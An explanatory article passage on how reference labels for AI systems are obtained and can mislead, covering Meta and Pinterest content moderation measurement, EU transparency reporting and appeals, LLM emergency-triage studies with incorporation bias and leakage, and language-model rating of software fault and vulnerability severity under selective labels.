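The models may really be more accurate. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta trained them on past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained this way can avoid individual reviewers' mistakes, but not the ones most reviewers share.

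The Decoder also relays that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test result for one model may not hold for its replacement, so anyone relying on the 13% figure needs to know which model it describes.

### Pinterest's system

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Pinterest, a platform for sharing images and videos, uses a language model to measure this prevalence. The system has run daily for more than a year.

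Each day Pinterest's system draws a probability sample of the content people saw. Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. The system therefore gives content a higher chance of selection if it had many views or if Pinterest's enforcement models gave it a high risk score. In the analysis, each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If one post was ten times as likely to be drawn as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much. At the same labeling cost, adding the risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

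Choosing the sample with scores from the enforcement models doesn't bias the measurement, as long as the labels are right. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, including content that the models wrongly score as safe. Such a post is unlikely to be drawn, but it gets a large weight when it is. The models' errors do make the measurement less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less informative in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by 63%.

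A separate language model then labels the sample. It reads an expert-reviewed description of the policy and returns a label with a short reason. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove content. Before a new measurement goes live, the model must do well enough on a gold set from policy experts, and its results must come close to those of human labelers, with three people voting on each item. Afterward, people check a random part of the daily sample, and the team retests the model on updated gold sets. The system also stores which versions of the model, the instructions and the policy produced each label, information that ordinary label databases tend to lose.

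Language model labels cost about 95% less than human labels, and results arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. Pinterest typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for one policy area. With human labelers alone, it could measure prevalence only monthly or quarterly. Using a model also means that fewer people have to look at disturbing material.

Dobi and colleagues describe the quality of the decisions as comparable to human review, but their comparison with expert labels had more mixed results. The table shows how many percentage points several labelers differed from one trained reviewer who was not a policy expert.

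| Labeler | Sensitivity, policy area A | False positive rate, A | Sensitivity, policy area B | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human reviewers voting | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Three model answers, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning setting) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

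The models' majority vote came close to the performance of a single reviewer. Compared with a majority vote of three people, its F1 score was about 5 points lower in area A and 3 points lower in area B. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. If Pinterest replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in area A, the labeler's sensitivity would rise by 18 points, and measured prevalence would rise even if nothing had changed on the platform. The team therefore repeats the gold set test with every model update.

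Pinterest had adjusted the instructions in area A to produce few false positives, which is sensible because even a tiny false positive rate can considerably inflate the estimate of prevalence when violations are rare. But the models' vote also missed more violations there than a single reviewer did, and missed violations are the most likely to be left out of both enforcement and measurement.

The team's investigation of unusual results has a similar bias. When an alert goes off, the system labels the same items again, and experts examine the flagged posts that influenced the figure most. Dobi and colleagues treat an unexpected rise as suspect until someone has checked it, because labeling errors tend to push the figure for a rare violation upward. If the labeler didn't recognize a new kind of violation, the figure would not rise, and experts would not find the violation among the flagged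 posts.

Random human checks could find violations the model misses, since they include posts it labeled harmless, but the checks would need to be large. If 1% of the sampled posts break a rule and the model misses a fifth of those, a check of 1,000 posts would include about two missed violations.

The labeling model is separate from the enforcement models, but Dobi and colleagues do not report how often they make the same mistakes. Pinterest could find out by comparing their outputs with the human labels it already collects. Outsiders can't, because the company keeps its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential. Meta publishes its prevalence figures, but the public knows less about its method than about Pinterest's.

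### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*, these must cover the accuracy of automated moderation systems, and very large platforms must report twice a year. Very large platforms are those with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835*, which sets out the templates for the reports, adds that companies must describe their automated tools, their exact purposes and any safeguards.

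In its report for the first half of 2025, Meta used the "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed, as its indicator of accuracy. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary content on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 18.5% in German.

The rate in every language is higher than the combined rate, probably because the combined rate also covers accounts. Facebook alone automatically closed 105 million accounts in the EU during this period, compared with 19 million automatic removals of ordinary content. If so, the combined rate of 4.1% mainly reflects decisions about fake accounts and isn't a good measure of the rate for posts.

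Meta cautions that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed, so it calls the rate an approximate indicator. Before fully launching a new AI tool, Meta had it only record what it would have done, and human reviewers assessed those decisions. After launch, Meta monitored appeals and could send a sample of the tool's decisions to human labelers if something looked abnormal. It also audited random samples of decisions. These checks could reveal errors that no user had challenged, but the published indicator includes only decisions that Meta reversed.

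Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates for their transparency reports, which should make the reports easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format from eight large social networks. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness.

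The act also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and the eight networks sent 630 million of these records in the second half of 2025. The records contain only information about the decision, such as its grounds. Researchers can't link them to particular posts, so they can't sample removals from the database and label the posts independently. It can also be hard to tell whether a person or a machine made a decision. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but described the same kind of action as not fully automated in their database entries.

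### What appeals can reveal

Appeals seem to offer an independent check, because users who appeal know what they meant by their posts. They can point out that a sentence was a quotation or a joke, which a reviewer may not have noticed. When the platform reverses a decision for this reason, it learns about a mistake it would otherwise have missed.

But most people don't appeal. In the EU, Facebook users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals of ordinary content in the first half of 2025, about 9% of the number of removals. Facebook restored the content in 35% of these cases, and the restorations equaled 3.3% of removals. Meta's labeled samples later that year suggested that about 10% of removals worldwide were wrong. The figures cover different places and periods, and some complaints concern earlier removals. But if the error rate in the EU was similar, appeals corrected only about a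 third of the wrongful removals there.

The results also vary a lot between policies:

| Reason for removal | Complaints as a share of removals | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% |
| Spam | 4% | 27% |

Facebook's decisions on hateful conduct may have been more accurate than those on nudity. Or whoever handled the appeals may have read the hateful conduct rule the same way as whoever made the first decision. If both thought that quoting a slur breaks the rule, the appeal would fail and the removal would count as correct, because the restoration rate measures only how often the two decisions agree.

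The check becomes weaker still if a similar model handles the appeals. In the social network example, the model wrongly removed 100 posts that quoted abuse. Suppose 10 of the users who wrote them appeal. Human reviewers might restore 9 of the posts, and 9 reversals among 900 removals give an overturn rate of 1%, far below the true error rate of 11%. A model that makes the same mistake about quotations would restore none, so the overturn rate would be zero. Meta said in March 2026 that people would continue to make the final decision on appeals when it disables an account. It did not say the same about appeals over individual posts.

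Appeals provide even less information about violations that stay online. Someone who reports a post can complain if Facebook leaves it up. EU users did this 1.9 million times for ordinary content, and Facebook then removed about 10% of that content. But someone must first see the post, object to it and report it, and members of a group who enjoy coded insults about outsiders are unlikely to report each other. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, so a platform can't replace labeling a sample with counting reports.

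### The Oversight Board's questions

The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, responded to the March 2026 announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw benefits in more advanced models, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They asked Meta to regularly audit the models' actual performance and to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

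In October, the Oversight Board announced that it would study language models in moderation to write guidance for the whole industry. The study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board also asked the public how companies should test and audit such systems.

With this access, the Board could ask who labeled the samples behind Meta's prevalence figures and its claim of 13% fewer mistakes. It can't learn this from the cases it normally reviews. Those cases come from appeals and Meta's referrals, so they are not a random sample of the models' decisions, and they seldom include violations that nobody noticed.

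## Clinical triage: labels that contain the answer under test

Nobody can reassess a patient's urgency a year later the way they could relabel an old social media post, whose text doesn't change, because the patient has since been treated and only the chart remains. Researchers who test a model against a chart it helped to write are partly comparing the model with itself. Medicine has established safeguards against this error, but only some recent studies of language models follow them.

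### Five levels of urgency

Emergency departments often have more patients than the staff can treat at once. A nurse or doctor therefore spends a few minutes with each new arrival and decides how soon that person needs care, which is called triage. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels:

| Level | The patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs immediate lifesaving treatment |
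| 2 | Is at high risk or in severe distress |
| 3 | Is stable and will probably need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Will probably need one resource |
| 5 | Will probably need none |

Under-triage, or rating a patient as less urgent than they are, can cause a dangerous delay. Over-triage takes staff away from people who need them more.

Experienced nurses seem to agree well with each other. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026), two emergency nurses rated 50 simulated cases with a weighted kappa of 0.84. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), two senior nurses reached 0.89 on 236 real cases, using Hong Kong's similar five-level scale.

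Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The usual version squares the gap between two ratings, so a difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighted kappa depends heavily on the mix of patients. Albalawi and colleagues drew the same number of cases from each level, but 86% of patients in the US hospital database they used were at level 2 or 3. Suppose two nurses differ by one level on 28% of patients and otherwise agree. Their weighted kappa would be 0.93 in the even sample but only about 0.72 in the hospital's usual mix, where two people guessing at random in those proportions would rarely be far apart. The Hong Kong sample was closer to an ordinary mix, so its 0.89 is stronger evidence of agreement. But those nurses each had more than ten years of experience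 and worked from written notes, not in a crowded waiting room.

### When the chart contains the model's suggestion

Incorporation bias occurs when the result of the test under evaluation is part of the reference standard. If doctors diagnose a disease partly because a blood test was positive, a study that compares the blood test with their diagnoses will overstate the test's accuracy.

A triage model could create the same problem. The model reads a patient's details and suggests level 3. The nurse would have chosen level 2 but accepts the suggestion because of anchoring. The hospital stores level 3 under the nurse's name. A year later, an analyst tests the model against the stored levels and counts its suggestion as correct.

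Suppose the model and unaided nurses would agree on 650 of 1,000 patients. If nurses who see the model's suggestions adopt them in 280 of the other 350 cases, the charts will match the model 93% of the time, although it agrees with nurses' own judgment only 65% of the time. If the model under-triages 40 patients, the most dangerous kind of error, and nurses adopt its suggestions for 32 of them, the charts will show only 8 of those errors.

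This sequence is plausible, but none of the triage studies discussed here documents it in a working emergency department. Several use MIMIC-IV-ED, the Boston hospital database that Albalawi and colleagues also used. Its visits date from 2011 to 2019, before staff could have consulted a chatbot. Some newer records date from after chatbots became available. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (2026), for example, uses triage levels from the charts of two California children's hospitals up to January 2025. Nothing suggests that a model influenced those levels, but as hospitals adopt triage software, researchers will need to know which nurses saw its suggestions.

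Two guidelines for studies of diagnostic tests address this. STARD 2015, a checklist of what such a study should report, includes why the researchers chose their reference standard and whether the people who applied it knew the result of the test under evaluation. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge a study's risk of bias. Its questions cover whether the reference standard is likely to classify patients correctly and whether people interpreted it without knowing the test's result. The original QUADAS, from 2003, also had an explicit question about whether the test formed part of the reference standard.

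If a nurse chose the triage level in the chart after seeing the model's suggestion, that level fails the QUADAS-2 criterion that the reference label be assigned without knowledge of the test's result. Following STARD would not prevent the error, since a study can report it openly and still have biased results. Neither guideline can be applied properly without a record of what the nurse saw.

### Who set the labels in recent triage studies

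In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on patients from a Greek university hospital. Their study and the two already mentioned all used labels from people, but obtained them differently:

| Study | Cases | Source of the reference labels | Best weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nedos and colleagues | 39,375 patients | The physician who triaged the patient | 0.47 |
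| Wong and Wong | 236 patients | Two senior nurses who reread the triage notes, with a third settling disagreements | 0.90 |
| Albalawi and colleagues | 1,000 simulated conversations based on real charts | The level in the original chart | 0.90 |

The Greek physicians could see their patients, while the models compared with them received only age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. The results therefore don't show that the models in the second and third studies were twice as good. Each patient in the Greek study also had only one label, so the study can't show how often a second physician would have disagreed. Its two best models, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5, are hard to compare because they had almost the same weighted kappa, but DeepSeek chose exactly the physician's level 59% of the time and Gemini only 44%.

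Wong and Wong did the best job of keeping the answer under test out of their labels. The senior nurses who reread the notes had the same information as the model and did not know the original level or what later happened to the patient. A system that looked up triage guidelines and similar past cases reached 0.90, while the same model without them reached 0.80. But labels made this way show how experts interpret a note, which may differ from how they would have judged the patient in person. The past cases also included levels assigned at the same hospital, so the system may have picked up local habits that the nurses shared.

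The third result is the hardest to interpret. The database contains no conversations between nurses and patients, so Albalawi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them, set during the Hajj pilgrimage. They gave GPT-4.1 each patient's correct ESI level and a description of how patients at that level should behave, but told it not to state the level. A level 1 patient might be unconscious, with a bystander answering the questions, while a level 5 patient mainly wanted reassurance.

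GPT-5.2 then rated the cases. It chose the correct level 41.8% of the time from the chart data alone and 71.1% of the time when it also had the conversations. For level 1 patients, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 93%. Albalawi and colleagues conclude that the context in conversations may help a model recognize urgent cases.

A simpler explanation is that the conversations revealed the correct triage level. When the researchers compared 50 of them with the charts, they found that the conversations repeated or rephrased clinical facts but added no new ones. The conversations did add behavior written to fit the correct level. That behavior may also have raised agreement between the two nurses, since both read the same conversations.

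Machine-learning researchers call this leakage. It is the reverse of incorporation bias, because the reference label has influenced the material given to the model. Albalawi and colleagues say that using the correct levels limits how realistic the conversations are, but they don't discuss leakage, and their results don't prove it occurred. They could test for it by having GPT-4.1 write conversations without the level, or with a wrong one, and checking whether the level given to GPT-4.1 affects GPT-5.2's answers.

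A milder form of this problem may affect studies that give a model the doctor's notes, as the study of California children did. The doctor usually writes these notes after triage, when the level the nurse assigned may already be in the chart.

Invented cases avoid the problem of contaminated charts, but whoever writes them partly decides the answers in advance. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 50 cases they had written, including some designed to require immediate care. Such a test can show whether a model recognizes a textbook emergency, but real patients don't arrive with a category already assigned.

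### When a model writes the answer key

The clearest documented case of a model being tested on its own answers is *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025). The study tested Claude models on triage, referral and diagnosis, using 2,000 emergency visits from the Boston database. The triage levels came from the charts, but the database did not record which specialist each patient should see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore named a specialty for each final diagnosis, and these specialties became the reference labels for referral.

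The same model then predicted the specialties from the patients' symptoms, basic details and vital signs, and scored 78.9%. Two older Claude models and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could search medical abstracts scored between 77.3% and 78.0%. The small gap gives little reason to think that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much from writing the labels. But the study tested no other company's models, so it can't show whether shared errors gave the Claude models an advantage as a group.

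Four clinicians checked the labels for 400 of the visits. On average they rated 81.5% of the specialties correct and most of the rest acceptable. They could already see the answers, so anchoring may have raised these figures. They also applied different standards. Of two who reviewed the same 200 visits, one rated 82% of the labels correct and the other 69%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's third task was to decide whether predicted diagnoses, including its own, matched those in the charts. In the clinicians' check, its decisions agreed with at least one of two clinicians 95.6% of the time and with both 70.7% of the time. The higher figure overstates the judge's reliability because the decision is yes or no, so the judge must agree with one of the clinicians whenever they disagree. The gap between the two figures implies that the clinicians disagreed about 25% of the time. When they agreed, the judge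 agreed with them 94% of the time (70.7 / 75.1). This is a good result, and the correct diagnoses came from the charts, not from Claude.

A model can also write reference answers without determining its own grade. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three specialists score seven models' answers to 25 questions without knowing which model wrote each one. GPT-4's answers scored highest, averaging 4.77 out of 5, so the researchers used them as reference answers for automatic graders. They then removed GPT-4's answers from the test and judged the graders by how well their scores matched the specialists'. GPT-4 was the best grader, with a correlation of 0.76. The test was fair to the graders because the specialists' scores remained the standard.

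### Model judges and physicians

The strongest recent evidence for a clinical LLM judge comes from the Mayo Clinic, where an AI assistant answers patients' questions about their surgery. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood et al., 2026) examined 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories, based on whether the question fell within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The judge classified the same exchanges afterward and chose the physicians' category 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

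The physicians labeled first, so the judge's answers could not have influenced the reference standard. The judge found that the assistant handled 71.1% of the exchanges correctly, close to the physicians' figure of 72.2%.

These totals are close partly because mistakes in opposite directions canceled out. The judge rejected 50 exchanges that the physicians had accepted and accepted 35 that the physicians had rejected. The 35 matter more for safety because they are faulty answers that automatic monitoring would miss, and they made up about a tenth of all the faulty answers. The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of the 35 may be shared errors. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they examined only the other 50 in detail. Having a different company's model judge the same exchanges would help show how much the shared model contributed.

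The choice of judge can change a result substantially. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had four models answer 40 invented cases about devices for treating blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o then graded the answers using the same written criteria. Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers 431 points out of 480, and GPT-4o gave them 273.

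Much of the difference came from answers in which Gemini had discussed the wrong case. Claude often gave these answers credit for sound medical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave almost none. Each judge ranked the other's answers highest. Their agreement was 0.153 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this figure seems to rest partly on reconstructed data, because the researchers had not kept all of GPT-4o's scores for individual cases.

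Dinc and Ardic left out human graders because they were studying disagreement, not accuracy, and they consider both ways of grading defensible. But good advice about someone else's condition is useless to a patient, and a physician grader could have pointed that out. Genovese and colleagues warn against AI systems certifying one another without human oversight. A benchmark that used only one of these judges would hide the disagreement entirely.

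Human labels can also be too weak to show how accurate a model is. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 models, most of them older, could identify which of 29 conditions each of 380 clinical notes showed. The best model reached an F1 score of about 72%. A medical student had labeled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident had labeled those from another, with guidance and spot checks from a senior radiologist.

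No note was labeled twice, so the study has no measure of human agreement. It also can't separate differences between the labelers from differences between the hospitals. The student found peptic ulcer disease in 4.4% of notes and the resident in 23.5%. The patients may have been very different, or the labelers may have had different ideas of what counts as the disease.

### Why outcomes only partly solve the problem

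Researchers could check what happened to the patients instead of relying on opinions. If a patient died or went to intensive care, the case was presumably urgent. But these outcomes also depend on triage, because triage affects treatment.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will get much worse unless they receive prompt care. A triage model flags 90 of them, along with 90 patients who would have been fine. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and this keeps 60 of the 90 endangered patients from getting worse. Anyone who later tests the model against the outcomes gets misleading results:

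| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who got worse | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 90 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Flagged patients who did not get worse | 90 | 150 |
| Precision | 50% | 17% |

The model looks worse because the treatment worked. Hospital admission can instead seem to confirm a triage rating, because a doctor who sees that a patient was rated urgent may be more inclined to admit them. Some urgent cases also have mild outcomes. A person with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and still go home the same day. STARD asks researchers to report any treatment given between the test and the reference standard, which reveals the problem but does not correct for it.

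Wong and Wong also checked the ratings against outcomes. Of 130 patients whose illness took a serious course, their system had rated 124 as high-risk, and the nurses who originally triaged them had rated 117. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the senior nurses' labels. But only the original nurses' decisions affected care. If a nurse caught an urgent case that the system would have missed, prompt treatment may have prevented a serious course, in which case the system's mistake wasn't counted. A patient whom the nurse under-triaged was more likely to get worse and be counted as the nurse's mistake. The comparison may therefore favor the system, though nobody knows by how much.

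### Models that change the records other models learn from

The same process can damage later models. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to die, and doctors intervene and the patient survives, the record links dangerous symptoms with survival. A new model trained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous these symptoms are. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes such models as potential "victims of their own success".

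Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems, as HealthDay reported. They tried three situations, whose results appear in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023):

- A model that predicted deaths was used and then retrained once on the resulting records. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, with sensitivity held at 90%, so it raised more false alarms.
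- A hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury, then built one that predicted deaths. The second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- Both models ran at the same time. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The ranges are wide because the results depend on how often doctors act on a warning and how well the treatment works, and the researchers had to assume both. The simulation does not show that any hospital has suffered this damage. It used conventional prediction models, not language models, but the mechanism depends only on people acting on a model's predictions, whatever the type of model.

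Retraining is not harmful in itself. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) took a model that predicts admissions from triage data and tested it on six years of later patients. Retraining every six months raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%, because the retrained model kept up with changes such as those between 2020 and 2022. Retraining probably did no damage here because this was a simulation, and the predictions did not affect anyone's care. To get the benefit without the damage, a hospital needs to record which patients the model flagged and how staff responded, as Mount Sinai also recommends.

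### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance for device manufacturers advises against comparing a new test with a combined result that includes the new test's own outcome, which would be incorporation bias. It also advises against rechecking only the cases where the test and the comparison disagree, and then calculating accuracy from the corrected results. A hospital would make the second mistake if experts reviewed only the charts where the nurse and the model chose different levels. The experts might turn some disagreements into agreements, but they would never review a case where both chose the same wrong level, so the model's score could only rise.

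In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software published in January 2025, the agency asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied it, the manufacturer should describe what information they had, whether they were blinded, how their answers were combined and how much they varied. A company that tested a triage model against charts would therefore have to explain whether the nurses had seen the model's suggestions.

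FDA guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose other methods. It also applies only to products that companies submit to the agency. Researchers who publish a benchmark, or hospitals that check a model against their own charts, may never have to answer these questions.

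## Fault severity: labels that decide which faults get investigated

Engineers discover that a software bug's severity rating is too high when they investigate the bug, but a bug wrongly rated as minor may never be investigated. Often nobody notices these low ratings, so the company's records make the labeler look more accurate than it is. In medical triage, even a patient whom a nurse rates as not urgent usually sees a doctor eventually, and the doctor may notice that the rating was too low.

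### Severity scales

In Bugzilla, a program for tracking software bugs, the person who reports a bug rates its severity from "blocker" to "trivial". According to *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), the people who sort incoming reports use this rating to decide what to look at first. Companies that run online services typically grade an outage by how many customers it affects and how badly. Maintenance engineers grade a worn part by how soon it might fail and what would happen if it did.

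Security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, have a more formal scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, describe how its third version works. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how easy it is to exploit, such as whether an attacker needs an account. One asks whether the damage can spread beyond the systems that the flawed component has authority over. The last three ask how badly an attack would harm confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), meaning whether the attacker could read data, change it or make it unusable. Each answer stands for a fixed number. If the damage can't spread, the score is

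score = exploitability + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Suppose a flaw lets any logged-in user alter records over the internet, but not read or delete them. The first four answers give an exploitability of 2.84. A high impact has a value of 0.56, so I is 0.56 and C and A are 0. The score is 6.5, which is in the medium range of 4.0 to 6.9. If the rater believes the attacker could also read the records, C becomes 0.56 and the score rises to 8.1, which is high. The answers that go into the formula are often judgment calls.

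Specialists often score the same vulnerability differently. In a test reported in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three of the office's cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, two to each vulnerability. The two specialists gave the same eight answers for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent.

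Matching on all eight answers is a strict standard. Two people who agreed on each question about 76% of the time would match on all eight only about 11% of the time, if their agreement on one question were independent of their agreement on the others. Different answers can also lead to the same severity level. NIST, the US standards agency whose analysts score vulnerabilities for the government, replied that its own analysts train for several months and that all their scores are double-checked.

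Published scores for the same vulnerability can still differ widely. Feng and colleagues compared two sources' scores for four vulnerabilities and found that the scores differed for three. One flaw let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. The government's database gave it a low score of 3.5, while the platform where a researcher had reported it gave it 8.1.

### Faults that nobody follows up

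Suppose a company has 1,000 faults to rate, 100 of them truly severe. A model flags 80 faults that are severe and 20 that are not. Engineers investigate only the flagged faults and correct the 20 mistaken ratings. The other 900 faults stay in the database as not severe.

The record shows a precision of 80%, which is correct, and no missed severe faults, although the model missed 20. The same record then becomes the reference for testing other models:

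| Model under test | True precision | True sensitivity | Precision by the record | Sensitivity by the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| A model that flags only the 80 known severe faults | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

A model that labels every fault correctly scores no better than the original, because its correct labels on the 20 severe faults that the original missed count as false alarms. The third model gets a perfect score because it misses the same 20 faults.

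Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalizing it in machine learning, and relates it to verification bias in medical research, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles a diagnosis. In an example from *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), a judge must release a defendant before trial for the court to learn whether that person would fail to appear.

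Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from the known ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains precise estimates under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with similar records, the checked cases do not differ from the rest. Judges may violate this because they see things in court that never enter the records. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. A model that rates faults from written reports may satisfy the first assumption, but the second fails if engineers never investigate the faults it rates low. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable for human decisions either, since people never check the cases they feel sure about.

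If the company investigates none of the 900 unflagged faults, any number of them could be severe, so the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. If engineers investigated a random 90 of the 900, they would expect to find two severe faults. But there is about a 12% chance that they would find none and conclude that the model misses nothing. If they did find two, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed faults would run from 3 to 67, which puts the model's sensitivity between 54% and 96%. The check would almost double the number of investigations and still leave the company unsure whether the model is good.

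Some missed faults become apparent when they cause harm. A pump may break down the week after an engineer rates its fault as minor. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and a company could check how its model had rated them. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's rating. But a severe flaw may be missing from the catalog because attacks went unnoticed or attackers haven't discovered it yet. Fixing a severe fault also prevents the harm that would have confirmed its rating, as treatment does for patients in triage.

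### How language models rate severity

Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities. The reference labels were the CVSS answers that the researcher and the software's vendor had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt gave the correct severity level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for rating every report "medium". Training a small model further on other reports raised accuracy to 56.3%, but Feng and colleagues chose the training settings based on results on the same 240 reports, so this figure is probably too high.

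Feng and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and current ones may be more accurate. The models' tendency to overrate severity is more informative than their accuracy. Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model identified more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low-severity. Feng and colleagues explain that a high rating needs only one plausible way for the flaw to cause serious harm, while a low rating requires knowing that no such way exists. Reports seldom establish that, and the models tended to assume that serious harm was possible.

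In one case, attackers could overwrite files and, according to the report, might use this to take over the server. The reference label for harm to confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the harm as high. A company that checked one model's rating against another's would have found no disagreement.

Overrating any single fault may be safer than underrating it, and engineers will discover the mistake if they investigate. But if a model rates 300 faults as severe and the engineers only have time to check 100, the other 200 go unchecked, and some of those may be truly severe.

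The reference labels may also be too high. Researchers who report vulnerabilities usually earn more for severe ones, so they have a reason to describe the worst that could happen. The platform scored the email flaw 8.1 on the assumption that an attacker could take over the account, which the researcher had never claimed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored it 6.1 on the same assumption, and 4.2 when the report separated what the researcher had demonstrated from what the researcher claimed. Feng and colleagues point out that no benchmark records how often independent experts disagree about the same report. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the models' 50% error rate is due to human disagreement.

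Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had language models score more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities from their short descriptions. GPT-5 did best, and Feng and colleagues put its average accuracy at about 79% per CVSS question. That is close to the 76% agreement implied by the inspector general's test, although the two figures come from different vulnerabilities and the specialists may have had more information. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that the models tended to make mistakes on the same vulnerabilities, which they attribute to vague descriptions. More detailed descriptions might prevent some of those mistakes.

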